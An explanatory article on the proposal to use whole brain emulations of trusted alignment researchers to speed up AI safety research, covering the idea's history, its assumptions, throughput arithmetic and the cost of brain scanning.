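# Uploading trusted alignment researchers to speed up AI safety work

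## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and humanity intend, including when those systems are more capable than people. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which a computer model reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. For about fifteen years, a small circle of researchers has discussed using emulation to speed up alignment research. A project would scan the brains of a few trusted researchers, meaning people whose competence and motives others would rely on for this work with little checking. It would then run the resulting models faster than real time and have them work on alignment, in the hope that they finish before anyone builds a dangerous AI system. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the plan has never been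 tried, even on a small scale. So far there are only measurements on animals and tissue, some cost estimates, and a good deal of argument.

Anna Salamon explains the worry behind alignment research in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She argues that an intelligent agent rearranges the world to suit its goals, that a more intelligent agent rearranges it more deeply, and that most very large changes would kill people. Values differ starkly even among animals, she adds, and the range of values that a designed mind could have seems much wider, so a developer who wants a powerful system to leave human life intact must give it values from a small part of that range.

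That argument alone does not make the work urgent. People fear running out of time partly because artificial general intelligence (AGI, software with roughly the intellectual range of a person) might improve quickly once it exists. Developers could copy it onto every suitable computer and move it to faster chips, and it could take over the research on its own successors. A race between developers would add to the danger by rewarding those who cut corners on safety. People also fear that dangerous AI might arrive soon. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, told a workshop in May 2023 that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, according to the proceedings, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023).

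### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three parts. Researchers first record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections to obtain a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses. They then build a computer model with those connections and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings. Cutting the brain into sections destroys it, so with present methods the original (the biological person who supplies the brain) is dead before the copy, or upload, exists. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards brain emulation.

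They take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce their causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They differ because a diary contains far too little information to work out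 the state of the brain behind it, and many different brains could have written the same pages.

The definition does not specify a level of detail. A modeller may treat neurons as simple units that add up their inputs and fire, or may track the individual ion channels in their membranes, and experts disagree about how much detail a faithful model of a mind would need. A model can therefore qualify as an emulation and still be a poor copy, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate quantity. The relevant quantity for the alignment proposal is fidelity, which is how closely an emulation matches the original in ability, memory, values and change over time.

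Colleagues trust a researcher partly because they have seen how she reasons and expect her to reason the same way about new questions, which make up most of alignment research. A simulation gives weak grounds for that expectation, because it matches the person only on the kinds of cases it learned from. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue on LessWrong, raises the same doubt about training a large neural network to predict brain activity instead of text. One participant thought this a little better than imitating words, because brain activity is closer to the source of behaviour, but still saw a serious chance that the network would go wrong outside the conditions of its training. The participant argued that data on the physical mechanism itself would let researchers deduce how the brain would behave instead of extrapolating from examples.

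### Running researchers faster

The dialogue concerned a plan by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, to scan a human brain in molecular detail and obtain uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The dialogue's organiser explained that anyone who wants AI to go well seems to have two options, slowing general AI progress or making alignment research more productive relative to it. Uploading seemed to offer a third, running the same researchers faster. Strictly speaking, this is a form of the second option. But better tools, more money and more recruits all change how the work gets done, and each might fail to help, whereas uploading would give researchers more time to work before the deadline without requiring a new method.

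This is measured by the speed-up, the subjective time an emulation lives through divided by the time on the clock. Salamon illustrates it with the race to build a nuclear bomb, in which she says the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first and could run its emulations a thousand times faster than real time, it would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. At a hundred times, the lower figure she mentions, it would have four hundred. Both results assume that the emulations are running from the first day of the lead, that hardware is plentiful, and that no rival catches up by stealing or repeating the work.

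Computers would seem a thousand times slower to a mind running a thousand times faster. Salamon counts this as an advantage in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for a 2011 conference, because researchers with abundant thinking time and scarce computation would lean towards deep theoretical understanding and away from brute-force methods. The same slowdown is a handicap for alignment work that depends on training and testing large models.

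Other workers could also be fast, so the case for emulations depends on trust as well as speed. The organiser of the dialogue compared the idea with the OpenAI Superalignment team's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, and thought the main difference was that people might reasonably trust an upload of a human more than they trust a language model. Salamon similarly said that emulations are a relatively known quantity and start with human values. At that point in her talk, she showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder that people with human values have also done harm.

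Writers on emulation often discuss two other uses alongside this one, and evidence for one use does not carry over to the others. The first is enhancement, in which engineers modify an upload until it becomes a superintelligence. A commenter on the dialogue thought this was the only version worth having, since ordinary researchers would fail however fast they ran. But enhancement removes much of the reason to trust the upload. Salamon likens the brain to spaghetti code, hard to improve piece by piece, and warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". The second use is to study an emulation to learn what people value or how to build AI with a more human architecture. That would need neither a speed-up nor an especially talented researcher, and it might succeed with an emulation too limited to do research. Running trusted researchers faster requires a complete, working copy of a particular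 person that can still learn, and the proposal is to leave that copy unenhanced.

### Where the idea came from

The 2008 roadmap supplied the technical requirements and much of the vocabulary. The strategic argument appeared soon afterwards and is hard to credit to one person. Salamon's 2011 abstract opens with an informal poll at a workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. That claim is broader than the proposal, but it shows that the idea was already circulating among a fairly small group. The abstract lists three ways emulations could help. People could use their knowledge of human psychology to choose candidates and design institutions in advance; fast, copyable emulations could monitor later AI systems; and high-speed emulations would supply much more researcher thinking per unit of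 computing power. The third is essentially the proposal, and Salamon described the accompanying talk as joint work with Carl Shulman. They have the best claim to an early written statement of the idea, though others may have thought of it first.

Later authors took up related ideas. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considered the possibility that the first emulations would not be as stable and loyal as everyone would want. *First human upload as AI Nanny*, which cites Salamon and Shulman's 2011 work, gives the upload a different job, helping to guard the world against dangerous AI without being superintelligent itself.

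*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises an online workshop held in March 2019 by the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation. The main question was whether emulation would reduce the danger from AI by letting humanity keep pace with it, or increase the danger, for instance by giving enormous power to one uploaded person of bad character. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, doubted that people could keep up at all and compared the attempt to helping horses compete with cars. Sandberg and Randal Koene, the foundation's chairman, concluded that the neuroscience needed for emulation need not speed up AI, because one can copy low-level neural processes without understanding the algorithms they carry out. The summary covers competition between humanity in general and machines, and does not mention a small team of uploads solving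 alignment.

The question became more pressing once people began to expect AGI sooner. In May 2023, Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether a concerted effort could achieve emulation sooner. The proceedings list "helping solve the AI alignment problem" among the possible benefits of emulations, but also mention the risk that insight into human cognition would speed up AI instead. Dalrymple presented his plan at the meeting, and Sandberg and Thiergart took part in the LessWrong dialogue later that year.

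The next workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024, covered more than emulation. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, lists sessions on brain–computer interfaces (devices that read from or write to a living brain) and the neuroscience of prosocial behaviour, as well as project proposals on human intelligence enhancement and gene editing. The emulation sessions had also split into "hi-fi" and "lo-fi" approaches. Some lo-fi work fits a model to detailed records of an animal's behaviour, which produces a simulation rather than an emulation unless someone shows that the internal causes match too. *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2025), which announced the 2025 meeting, describes neurotechnology as a possible "AI defense strategy". It puts the institute's grants for neurotechnology and safe AI at $5 million a year, with a separate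 $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation. In 2023 the three winning workshop projects had shared $6,000. Interest has grown, but much of it has gone to related approaches that are cheaper and less exact than the original proposal.

### What would have to be true

In 2023, the Foresight Institute named three conditions for the strategy: AGI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems. These conditions mostly concern timing and side effects. They presuppose that the emulations would do the job once they existed, which depends on further assumptions.

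The plan assumes that more thinking time would solve alignment. Commenters on the LessWrong dialogue disagreed about this. One believed that a community of ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work could probably succeed, provided the problem has a solution. Another guessed that the same community would settle on a plausible but wrong answer, and that everyone would die as a result. Both offered only their judgement. Even a correct answer might go unused, because developers outside the project would have to adopt it.

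The proposal also assumes that a scan can capture the person, and that the copy can still learn while keeping the original's values. The copy might not be able to learn, because long-term memory depends on synaptic plasticity, lasting change in the connections between neurons, and a model can reproduce the brain's fast electrical activity without it. The result would be a frozen emulation, which can react and converse but cannot form lasting memories. Dalrymple, whose plan revived the discussion, wrote in the comments that any uploading process he knew of would probably produce a frozen emulation. He added that he did not think even an upload with working plasticity would save the world, which was part of the reason he had stopped pursuing the idea.

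The proposal also assumes that the copies can be run fast at an affordable price, and one commenter complained that the dialogue took this for granted. Someone also has to oversee the emulations. Shulman observed that it would be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, loyal and humane, but this is harder to arrange if the scan kills the original. The pool of volunteers is already small because candidates must also be good at alignment research, and a commenter feared that those who came forward would be highly unusual and possibly fanatics. Others replied that sane people have joined expeditions with terrible death rates for a cause, and that the terminally ill would have little to lose.

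The emulations must also arrive in time. An upload "before 2040" is of little use if Thiergart's estimate of five years from 2023 is right. Salamon was least sure of this part of her argument. The three inputs to emulation are hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. All three also advance brain-like AI, so spending money to speed up emulation might also bring dangerous AI sooner.

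Finally, the proposal assumes that there is no cheaper source of trustworthy research. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, told the 2023 workshop that emulation would be viable only if its total cost were no higher than that of AGI. He was speaking of economic competition in general, but a funder with a fixed budget for alignment faces much the same comparison.

That makes seven assumptions: thinking time is enough, the scan works, the copy learns and keeps its values, it runs fast and affordably, people can oversee it, it arrives in time, and nothing cheaper would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a probability of 0.8, which most people would call likely. If they are independent, the probability that all seven hold is

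0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. A person could think every single step likely to succeed and still have to bet against the plan.

The steps are not independent, though, and the dependence could make the overall probability higher or lower than the product. A scan detailed enough to show the molecules at each synapse would help both to capture the person and to model how synapses change. If those two steps always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one, and the product would rise to 0.8 to the sixth power, about 0.26. Success at one step can also make another less likely. More biological detail may improve fidelity, but it makes the emulation slower and more expensive to run. The computers that could run an emulation at high speed could also run other AI, and a commenter on the dialogue expected rival systems to overtake the uploads for this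 reason. Seven steps with a probability of 0.8 each can have any overall probability from zero to 0.8. It is zero if at least one step fails in every possible case, and 0.8 if all seven always fail together.

The safe procedure is to estimate each step on the supposition that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The product is then exact, whatever the dependence:

P(all) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two), and so on.

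Estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded tends to raise the estimates for later steps. If a scan had captured a human being, the field would probably have attracted much more money and talent, and the odds of solving the hardware problem would be better than they look today.

Multiplication also assumes that every step is necessary, and some may not be. Dalrymple thought a frozen emulation might still be useful if people can break a large intellectual task into small pieces and solve each one with little memory of the rest, an idea called factored cognition. He was very unsure that they can. If the assumption about cheaper sources fails, the emulations would still work but would be a poor use of the money.

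## How much alignment research faster thinking would buy

The first of the seven assumptions is that more thinking time would solve alignment. To judge it, one can treat alignment research as a job of a certain size and ask how much of the job a few fast emulations could do. The unit for this is the researcher-year, the work one full-time researcher does in a year at ordinary human speed. Before any deductions,

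researcher-years = number of emulations × speed-up × calendar years

Ten emulations running at five times real time would do 50 researcher-years of work per calendar year, or 500 in a decade. Hardware seems likely to limit emulations to roughly that speed.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical field thus supplies about 600 researcher-years a year, twelve times as much as the ten emulations, and matching it at the same speed would take 120 of them. If the field kept doubling every three years until 2040, the date by which Dalrymple hoped for the first uploads, it would have about 19,000 people. Few fields grow that fast for that long, but ordinary recruitment is still a serious alternative to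 uploading.

The size of the whole job is much harder to estimate. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong post, estimates that 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work have been done since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000, and guesses that the field is 10 to 20% of the way to a solution. At the middle value, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 researcher-years, with 40,000 to 90,000 still to do. Finishing in a decade would take 800 to 1,800 emulations running at five times real time. These numbers deserve little weight individually, because most of the post's estimates came from language models, whose answers differed, and the percentage is a guess. Progress may also not be proportional to effort.

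The post also compares alignment with other large problems, using a scale drawn by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. By the post's estimates, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the Apollo programme, including the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.5 million. Further along the scale is P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it. A project with several hundred emulations could make a real difference to a problem the size of steam-engine safety. A problem the size of Apollo would need about 70,000 emulations for a decade, and a commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* estimated that all the world's computers could run fewer than 10,000, even with a fairly simple model of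 each neuron.

### Work that thinking faster does not shorten

The researcher-year formula assumes that a project consists entirely of thinking. But thinking faster doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for training runs to finish, for experiments on AI systems to produce results, or for outside people to review a draft or grant access to a model.

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in the 1960s that extra processors speed up only part of a program. Let a project at ordinary speed take one unit of time, and let f be the share of that time spent thinking. A speed-up of s shrinks the thinking from f to f/s and leaves the other 1 − f as it was. The project now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so

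gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose f is 0.7 and s is 5. The waiting still takes 0.3 and the thinking takes 0.14, which makes 0.44 in all and a gain of about 2.3. With unlimited speed the thinking takes no time, the waiting still takes 0.3, and the gain stops at about 3.3. The value 0.7 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of project time spent thinking (f) | Gain at 5× speed | Gain at 100× speed | Gain at unlimited speed |
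|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 50 | 100 |

Salamon multiplied a four-year lead by a thousand to get four thousand subjective years. If thinking takes up 70% of an ordinary project, emulations with that lead and speed would complete about 13 years' worth of ordinary research and spend nearly all their subjective time waiting for the work other than thinking. Even at 99%, they would complete about 360 years' worth. Operators could pause them during the waits, which would save money and spare them the tedium, but the results would arrive no sooner.

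The formula describes a single chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. A researcher can work on a second project while the first model trains, so a team with many projects can get more total work out of a high speed-up than the table suggests. But the team cannot finish any one chain of experiments faster than the formula allows, and every extra project needs its own share of the computers.

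### Theory and experiment

The value of f varies across alignment research. At one extreme, researchers in subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them) need little besides time, colleagues and something to write on. At the other, researchers train a large model in a new way and test whether it behaves better. Training can take months, and a researcher thinking at five times normal speed would experience a one-month run as five months.

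Much of the field falls in between. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained neural network are doing, requires constant experiment, but the experiments can be small. The organiser of the dialogue described Olah's approach as taking the simplest system one does not understand, understanding it really well, and then adding complexity. A commenter on the person-years post, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, likewise observed that people can run and repeat alignment experiments with small resources. Such work keeps f fairly high, at least until researchers have to move on to the large systems they are worried about.

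So the value of a speed-up depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Some researchers compare it to P versus NP because they think current methods will be useless on superhuman systems and success requires an abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on. If they are right, f is close to 1 and a fast theorist would be very valuable. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls this view a little implausible and predicts that alignment will be more like nuclear safety or air safety. Engineers in those fields add one precaution after another, study how things fail, and fix the weaknesses they find. This work requires testing real systems, so emulations would speed it up much less.

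The author also suggests that sufficiently trustworthy AI systems might one day do most of the labour, leaving ideas, planning, supervision and checking to people. The remaining work would be nearly all thinking, which would suit emulations better. But a project that already had such systems would need emulations less.

### Many copies of one person

The researcher-year formula also treats ten emulations as ten times as good as one. Ten researchers working at the same time do less than that, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time explaining their results to each other. Economists who model research often represent this parallelisation penalty by raising the number of researchers, N, to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. With the gain from Amdahl's law put in place of the raw speed-up, the formula becomes

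effective researcher-years = N^λ × gain × calendar years

If λ is 1, there is no penalty. At an illustrative value of 0.7, ten researchers do the work of five, a hundred do the work of 25, and a thousand do the work of about 126. If f is also 0.7, ten emulations running at five times real time would deliver about 11 effective researcher-years per calendar year instead of 50.

Copies of one person would probably duplicate each other's work more than a team of different people would. They would start out having read the same papers and with the same hunches, so left to themselves they would all try the same approach first. A manager could give them different topics, and they would grow apart as they worked if they can learn, but they would still share the original's blind spots. People with a promising intuition about alignment are rare, and copying one of them would produce more work on that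 intuition without adding new ones to the field.

But researchers vary widely in productivity. The same commenter on the person-years post noted that a small number of people account for a large share of publications and citations. If the best researcher produces ten times as much as an average one, then ten copies of her, with λ at 0.7, do the work of about fifty average researchers. According to the post, so few people are qualified or motivated to work on P versus NP that the effort would be hard to expand. If alignment is a similar problem, copying researchers would remove that obstacle.

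A project with a fixed computing budget would have to choose between more copies and faster ones. If running one emulation at twice the speed takes as much computing as running two, a little more speed is the better use of that computing as long as the share of the project's time spent thinking, at its current speed, is above λ. With f and λ both at 0.7, extra speed and extra copies are equally useful at real time, and extra copies are more useful at any higher speed. A theoretical project with f at 0.99 would still spend 95% of its time thinking at a speed-up of five, so it should run a few copies as fast as it can. An experimental project would do better with many copies at an ordinary pace, as long as it has the resources for the experiments they want to run.

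### A hundred years of research

All of this measures effort, which may not be what alignment lacks. The two commenters on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* disagreed on this point when they discussed what a community of ordinary researchers could do with a hundred years. The optimist added that the community could also discover whatever else would help, including ways to enhance its own members. The pessimist expected it to make a plausible but fatal mistake.

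A hundred years is a generous allowance. In that time the technical field, at its 2025 size, would put in 60,000 researcher-years, well within the 40,000 to 90,000 that the middle estimate leaves to be done. Emulations running at five times real time would still need twenty calendar years to do a hundred years of work if it were all thinking, and about 44 if thinking made up 70% of it. In the second case, even unlimited speed would leave thirty years of waiting. At five times real time, emulations that first ran in 2040 would therefore finish in 2060 at the earliest. A much higher speed-up could bring that date forward, but only if the work were almost pure theory.

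The pessimistic guess drew two questions in reply. The first was whether the commenter meant the current field, its top tenth, or a population made up entirely of copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist. The second was why the community would have to act on its answer at all. One suggested explanation was that the pessimist assumed someone would build AGI when the time was up, using whatever solution looked most plausible. Another was that the pessimist could already see that most approaches the community might think of would fail, and expected the community not to see this even after a century of study. If so, the follow-up question was whether the pessimist claimed to know better than all of them or expected them to learn the wrong lessons. The last question was whether being allowed to choose the members would help.

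These questions are hard for the pessimist to answer. If someone can see today that a wide range of approaches will fail, other careful people should be able to see it too within a century. If nobody can see it today, the confident prediction has little support. The pessimist could reply that a few people can tell good solutions from bad ones, but that communities settle on an answer by reputation and consensus. That is plausible, and it makes the choice of members very important. It also favours the proposal somewhat, because a project that copies a few chosen researchers decides exactly who is in the community. But the project would have to identify the people with good judgement in advance, which is hard if few people can tell good solutions from bad ones.

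The two predictions could also both be right, because the optimist said that the community is capable of solving alignment, while the pessimist predicted which answer it would pick. The community might produce the correct answer but choose a different one.

### Telling a correct solution from a wrong one

Yudkowsky denies in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment is impossible in principle. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the "simple ideas that actually work robustly in practice", people could probably build an aligned system from it. The textbook would be valuable mostly because people had already found out which ideas work and left out the rest. Emulations with a hundred subjective years could write a textbook too, but they would have to decide what belongs in it without having built the systems it describes.

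*On AGI Ruin*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, condenses Yudkowsky's argument to a list of short claims. One is that people could still solve the problem if they had enough time and a failed attempt did not kill everyone, but that they have neither advantage. Another is that an attempt too weak to kill anyone does not show researchers whether their solution works. Faster thinking would supply some of the missing time, but it would not make failure survivable, and engineers have usually relied on surviving their failures. Boilers exploded for decades while people learned to make steam engines safe, and rocket engineers lost many rockets before Apollo. If alignment researchers cannot learn this way, the effort those problems took is a poor guide to how much alignment will take.

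Much depends on how well reviewers judge candidate solutions. Suppose that one in every hundred candidates is correct, and that reviewers accept 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, they accept 90 correct and 495 wrong, so an accepted solution has only about a 15% chance of being right. Faster thinking produces the 10,000 candidates sooner but doesn't change that chance. If reviewers accepted only 0.1% of wrong candidates, an accepted solution would be right about 90% of the time.

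Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers with the original error rates judge independently, and all three must approve, an accepted solution is right about 98% of the time. If the three are copies of one person and all judge alike, the chance stays at 15%. This is a strong argument for emulating several dissimilar people and for having biological researchers outside the project check the results. But outside checking happens at ordinary human speed, so faster emulations can't shorten it. If it takes up a tenth of an ordinary project, the whole project can be sped up at most tenfold.

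Mathematicians can often recognise a dead end long before they have a solution, which gives some hope that alignment researchers could do the same. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, mathematicians have ruled out three whole lines of attack on P versus NP, though they have not settled the question. Alignment researchers have less to show after twenty-five years and thousands of person-years of work. Some of them regard most of that work as steady progress, while others suspect that most of it will turn out to be useless for superhuman systems. Given this disagreement, they would probably also find it hard to agree on whether they had solved the problem.

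The post's author questions the assumption that makes the outlook so bleak, which is that a method for shaping a system's motives stops working once the system is clever enough to understand it. The author points out that evolution gave people motives such as attachment to their families, and that someone who understands where these motives come from, down to the hormones involved, can still be happily moved by them. If AI systems are similar, tests on weaker models would provide some evidence about stronger ones, and researchers could approach a solution gradually. The example is one person's report about one kind of mind, so it is weak evidence. But it raises the question the two commenters would need to answer, which is whether methods that work on safe systems usually keep working as the systems become more capable. If they do, a hundred years of research has a good chance of success.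 If they tend to fail at the point where failure becomes fatal, the extra years mainly produce better arguments for an untested answer.

Emulations could spend some of their time on this problem, looking for ways to test a solution before anyone has to depend on it. They could also report that they had found nothing safe enough to use, which would be valuable if developers took notice.

### Whether developers would use the results

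One commenter on the dialogue expected that faster researchers would not make much difference. The commenter thought it at least as likely that they would produce nothing useful, or something useful that people then ignored. The commenter argued that the world already has a completely effective safety strategy, which is not to build powerful AGI, but there is no prospect of everyone following it, and saw no reason why everyone would follow the advice of some uploads instead. The commenter thought that, at most, someone might take a single decisive action based on the uploads' work, and that an upload capable of guiding such an action would itself be an AGI.

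The comparison is somewhat unfair to the uploads. A company that agrees not to build AGI gives up the whole product, whereas a company that adopts a better training method may give up very little, or even gain by it. Companies' refusal to forgo AGI therefore doesn't show that they would refuse a better training method. Adoption depends heavily on how much developers must give up, so uploads that wanted their work used would have a reason to look for a solution that requires little sacrifice as well as a correct one.

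A recent dispute concerns the same point. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Mowshowitz, includes a second-hand report that Dalrymple has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from around 70% to under 5%. He reportedly believes that training models on written principles makes them good, that very large amounts of training on tasks with automatically checked answers makes them bad, and that customers' reactions will push developers towards the first method. Mowshowitz replied that any plan that relies on everyone adopting the better technique will fail because of ordinary human foolishness. He also objected to the arithmetic, arguing that a 95% chance of successful alignment means at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, since catastrophe is possible even with aligned systems.

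If Dalrymple is right, a sound and inexpensive method would spread by itself, and the emulations would only have to publish it. If Mowshowitz is right, the project would also need a law, an agreement between companies, or control over the leading developer. Biological people would have to negotiate any of these at ordinary speed. A project inside a leading AI company could most easily persuade its own employer, which could start using the results at once. It would still have to persuade that company's rivals, which would have good commercial reasons to be suspicious of safety advice from a competitor's uploads.

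## Scanning a brain and modelling how its neurons work

Before an emulation can do any research, someone has to scan a particular brain in enough detail to rebuild it in software. Existing plans follow largely the same order. A team preserves the brain, slices or expands it, images every part, traces each neuron through the images, identifies the molecules that determine how each synapse behaves, and fits a mathematical model to the result. No team has yet produced a faithful copy of any animal's brain this way.

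The scan destroys the brain, and no gentler method has nearly enough resolution. Synapses are visible only at a resolution of ten or twenty nanometres, and scanners that work through the skull, such as functional MRI, cannot even distinguish single neurons. The project can therefore scan each person only once. If the team learns afterwards that it should have labelled another protein, the tissue may no longer exist.

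Zanichelli and colleagues point out that technicians can take as long as they like to section and image fixed brain tissue, whereas anyone recording a living brain has to keep it alive. They consider mapping a whole mammalian brain difficult but possible, and expect that recording all its neurons at once will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. A project that scanned a human volunteer would therefore have a detailed map of the brain's structure but very little data on the neurons' activity.

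### Electrons, light and X-rays

Electron microscopes produced nearly all the existing synapse-level maps. They image each thin section of tissue in pixels about ten nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data would take up one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human one, though the best compression so far would reduce the human figure to about 20 exabytes. The greyscale images show the shape of a synapse but very little about its receptors and ion channels, which help determine how strongly it acts.

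Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope, which blurs together points less than about 200 nanometres apart. To get round this limit, researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent in nappies and make it swell. After a twentyfold expansion, points that were ten nanometres apart are 200 nanometres apart, and the microscope can separate them. Researchers have reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace every neuron in a piece of mouse cortex. They can also stain chosen proteins with fluorescent dyes, so the same images show some of the tissue's chemistry.

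A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that gives off very intense X-rays. These pass through thick tissue, so the tissue needs far less slicing, and software can build a three-dimensional image from views at many angles. Researchers have resolved individual synapses with X-rays under special laboratory conditions, but their images of whole brains show only cells. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple explained that a synchrotron scan could tag only a handful of proteins, because the beam has a single wavelength and few kinds of atom make usable labels. A light microscope, by comparison, can distinguish many dyes by colour.

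The choice between expansion with light and X-rays therefore depends on whether the shape of a synapse reveals its chemistry. If it does, X-rays are better because they are much faster. If it doesn't, the project needs light microscopes and a great many labels.

### Tracing the neurons

Software follows each neuron from image to image. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people have to proofread its work. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) says proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. He cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that put the cost of imaging a whole mouse brain at $200–300 million and the cost of proofreading it at $7–21 billion.

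Proofreading has since become much cheaper. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, was trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognise realistic shapes, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. According to Schons, it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would reduce the cost for a mouse brain to roughly $90–260 million. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one its own combination of coloured protein labels. A human brain is still far beyond these methods. Proofreading one would take about 20 billion hours at the rate Schons gives for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

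Slicing also leaves gaps. Michał Januszewski of Google Research describes one remedy in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A generative model redraws the tissue where two blocks meet, removing the seam so that later software can mostly ignore it. A plausible join may be good enough for a map of a typical fly, but an upload needs one person's actual connections, and a wrong guess at a seam would be hard to notice. The harm depends on where the errors fall. A commenter on the dialogue observed that people can lose many scattered neurons without noticing, but that losing 1% is catastrophic if that 1% includes the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

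### What a human scan would cost

Dalrymple had been quoting a figure of about $100 billion, and the organiser of the dialogue asked him to multiply it out. He started from a central nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres and expanded it 11 times in each direction, which increases the volume by 11³, or 1,331. A light-sheet microscope, which lights up one thin plane of the sample at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres (10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres) a second. The rest is arithmetic:

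1,400 cm³ × 1,331 ≈ 1.9 m³

1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3 × 10⁸ seconds in ten years ≈ 600,000 microscopes

600,000 × $200,000 each = $120 billion

This sum pays only for the microscopes, not for research or running costs. At one per square metre, the microscopes would fill a floor about 780 metres on each side.

Dalrymple's synchrotron estimate was $3 billion. He used the same volume of 1.9 cubic metres because he kept the expansion to get accurate synapse sizes. A beamline, one of the experimental stations around a synchrotron, takes about 600 seconds to image a cubic millimetre. Dalrymple assumed that engineers could make this ten times faster, which gives about 3,000 beamline-years, or 300 beamlines for ten years at $10 million each. Without that improvement, the cost would be $30 billion. The improved beamline would image expanded tissue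 about 1,700 times as fast as his light-sheet microscope, for fifty times the price.

Newer light microscopy methods would reduce the time needed to scan a human brain. LICONN, which expands tissue so that every neuron in it can be traced, images 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue (measured before expansion) in 6.5 hours. At that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, compared with six million on Dalrymple's figures. ExA-SPIM, a recent light-sheet microscope design, collects data 56 times faster than the microscope used for LICONN. Combining the two would reduce the time to about 16,000 microscope-years, so 16,000 microscopes could finish in one year. At around $200,000 each, they would cost a little over $3 billion.

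Nearly all of the gap comes from the assumed speed. Dalrymple's microscope covers 7.5 cubic micrometres of original tissue a second, LICONN covers 43, and the combination would cover about 2,400. But nobody has built the combination. ExA-SPIM does not yet have the resolution to trace every neuron, and the estimate assumes that better sample preparation would provide it without reducing the speed. People or robots would also have to process about 1.2 million blocks of tissue, which would take 900 people a year at an hour and a half per block.

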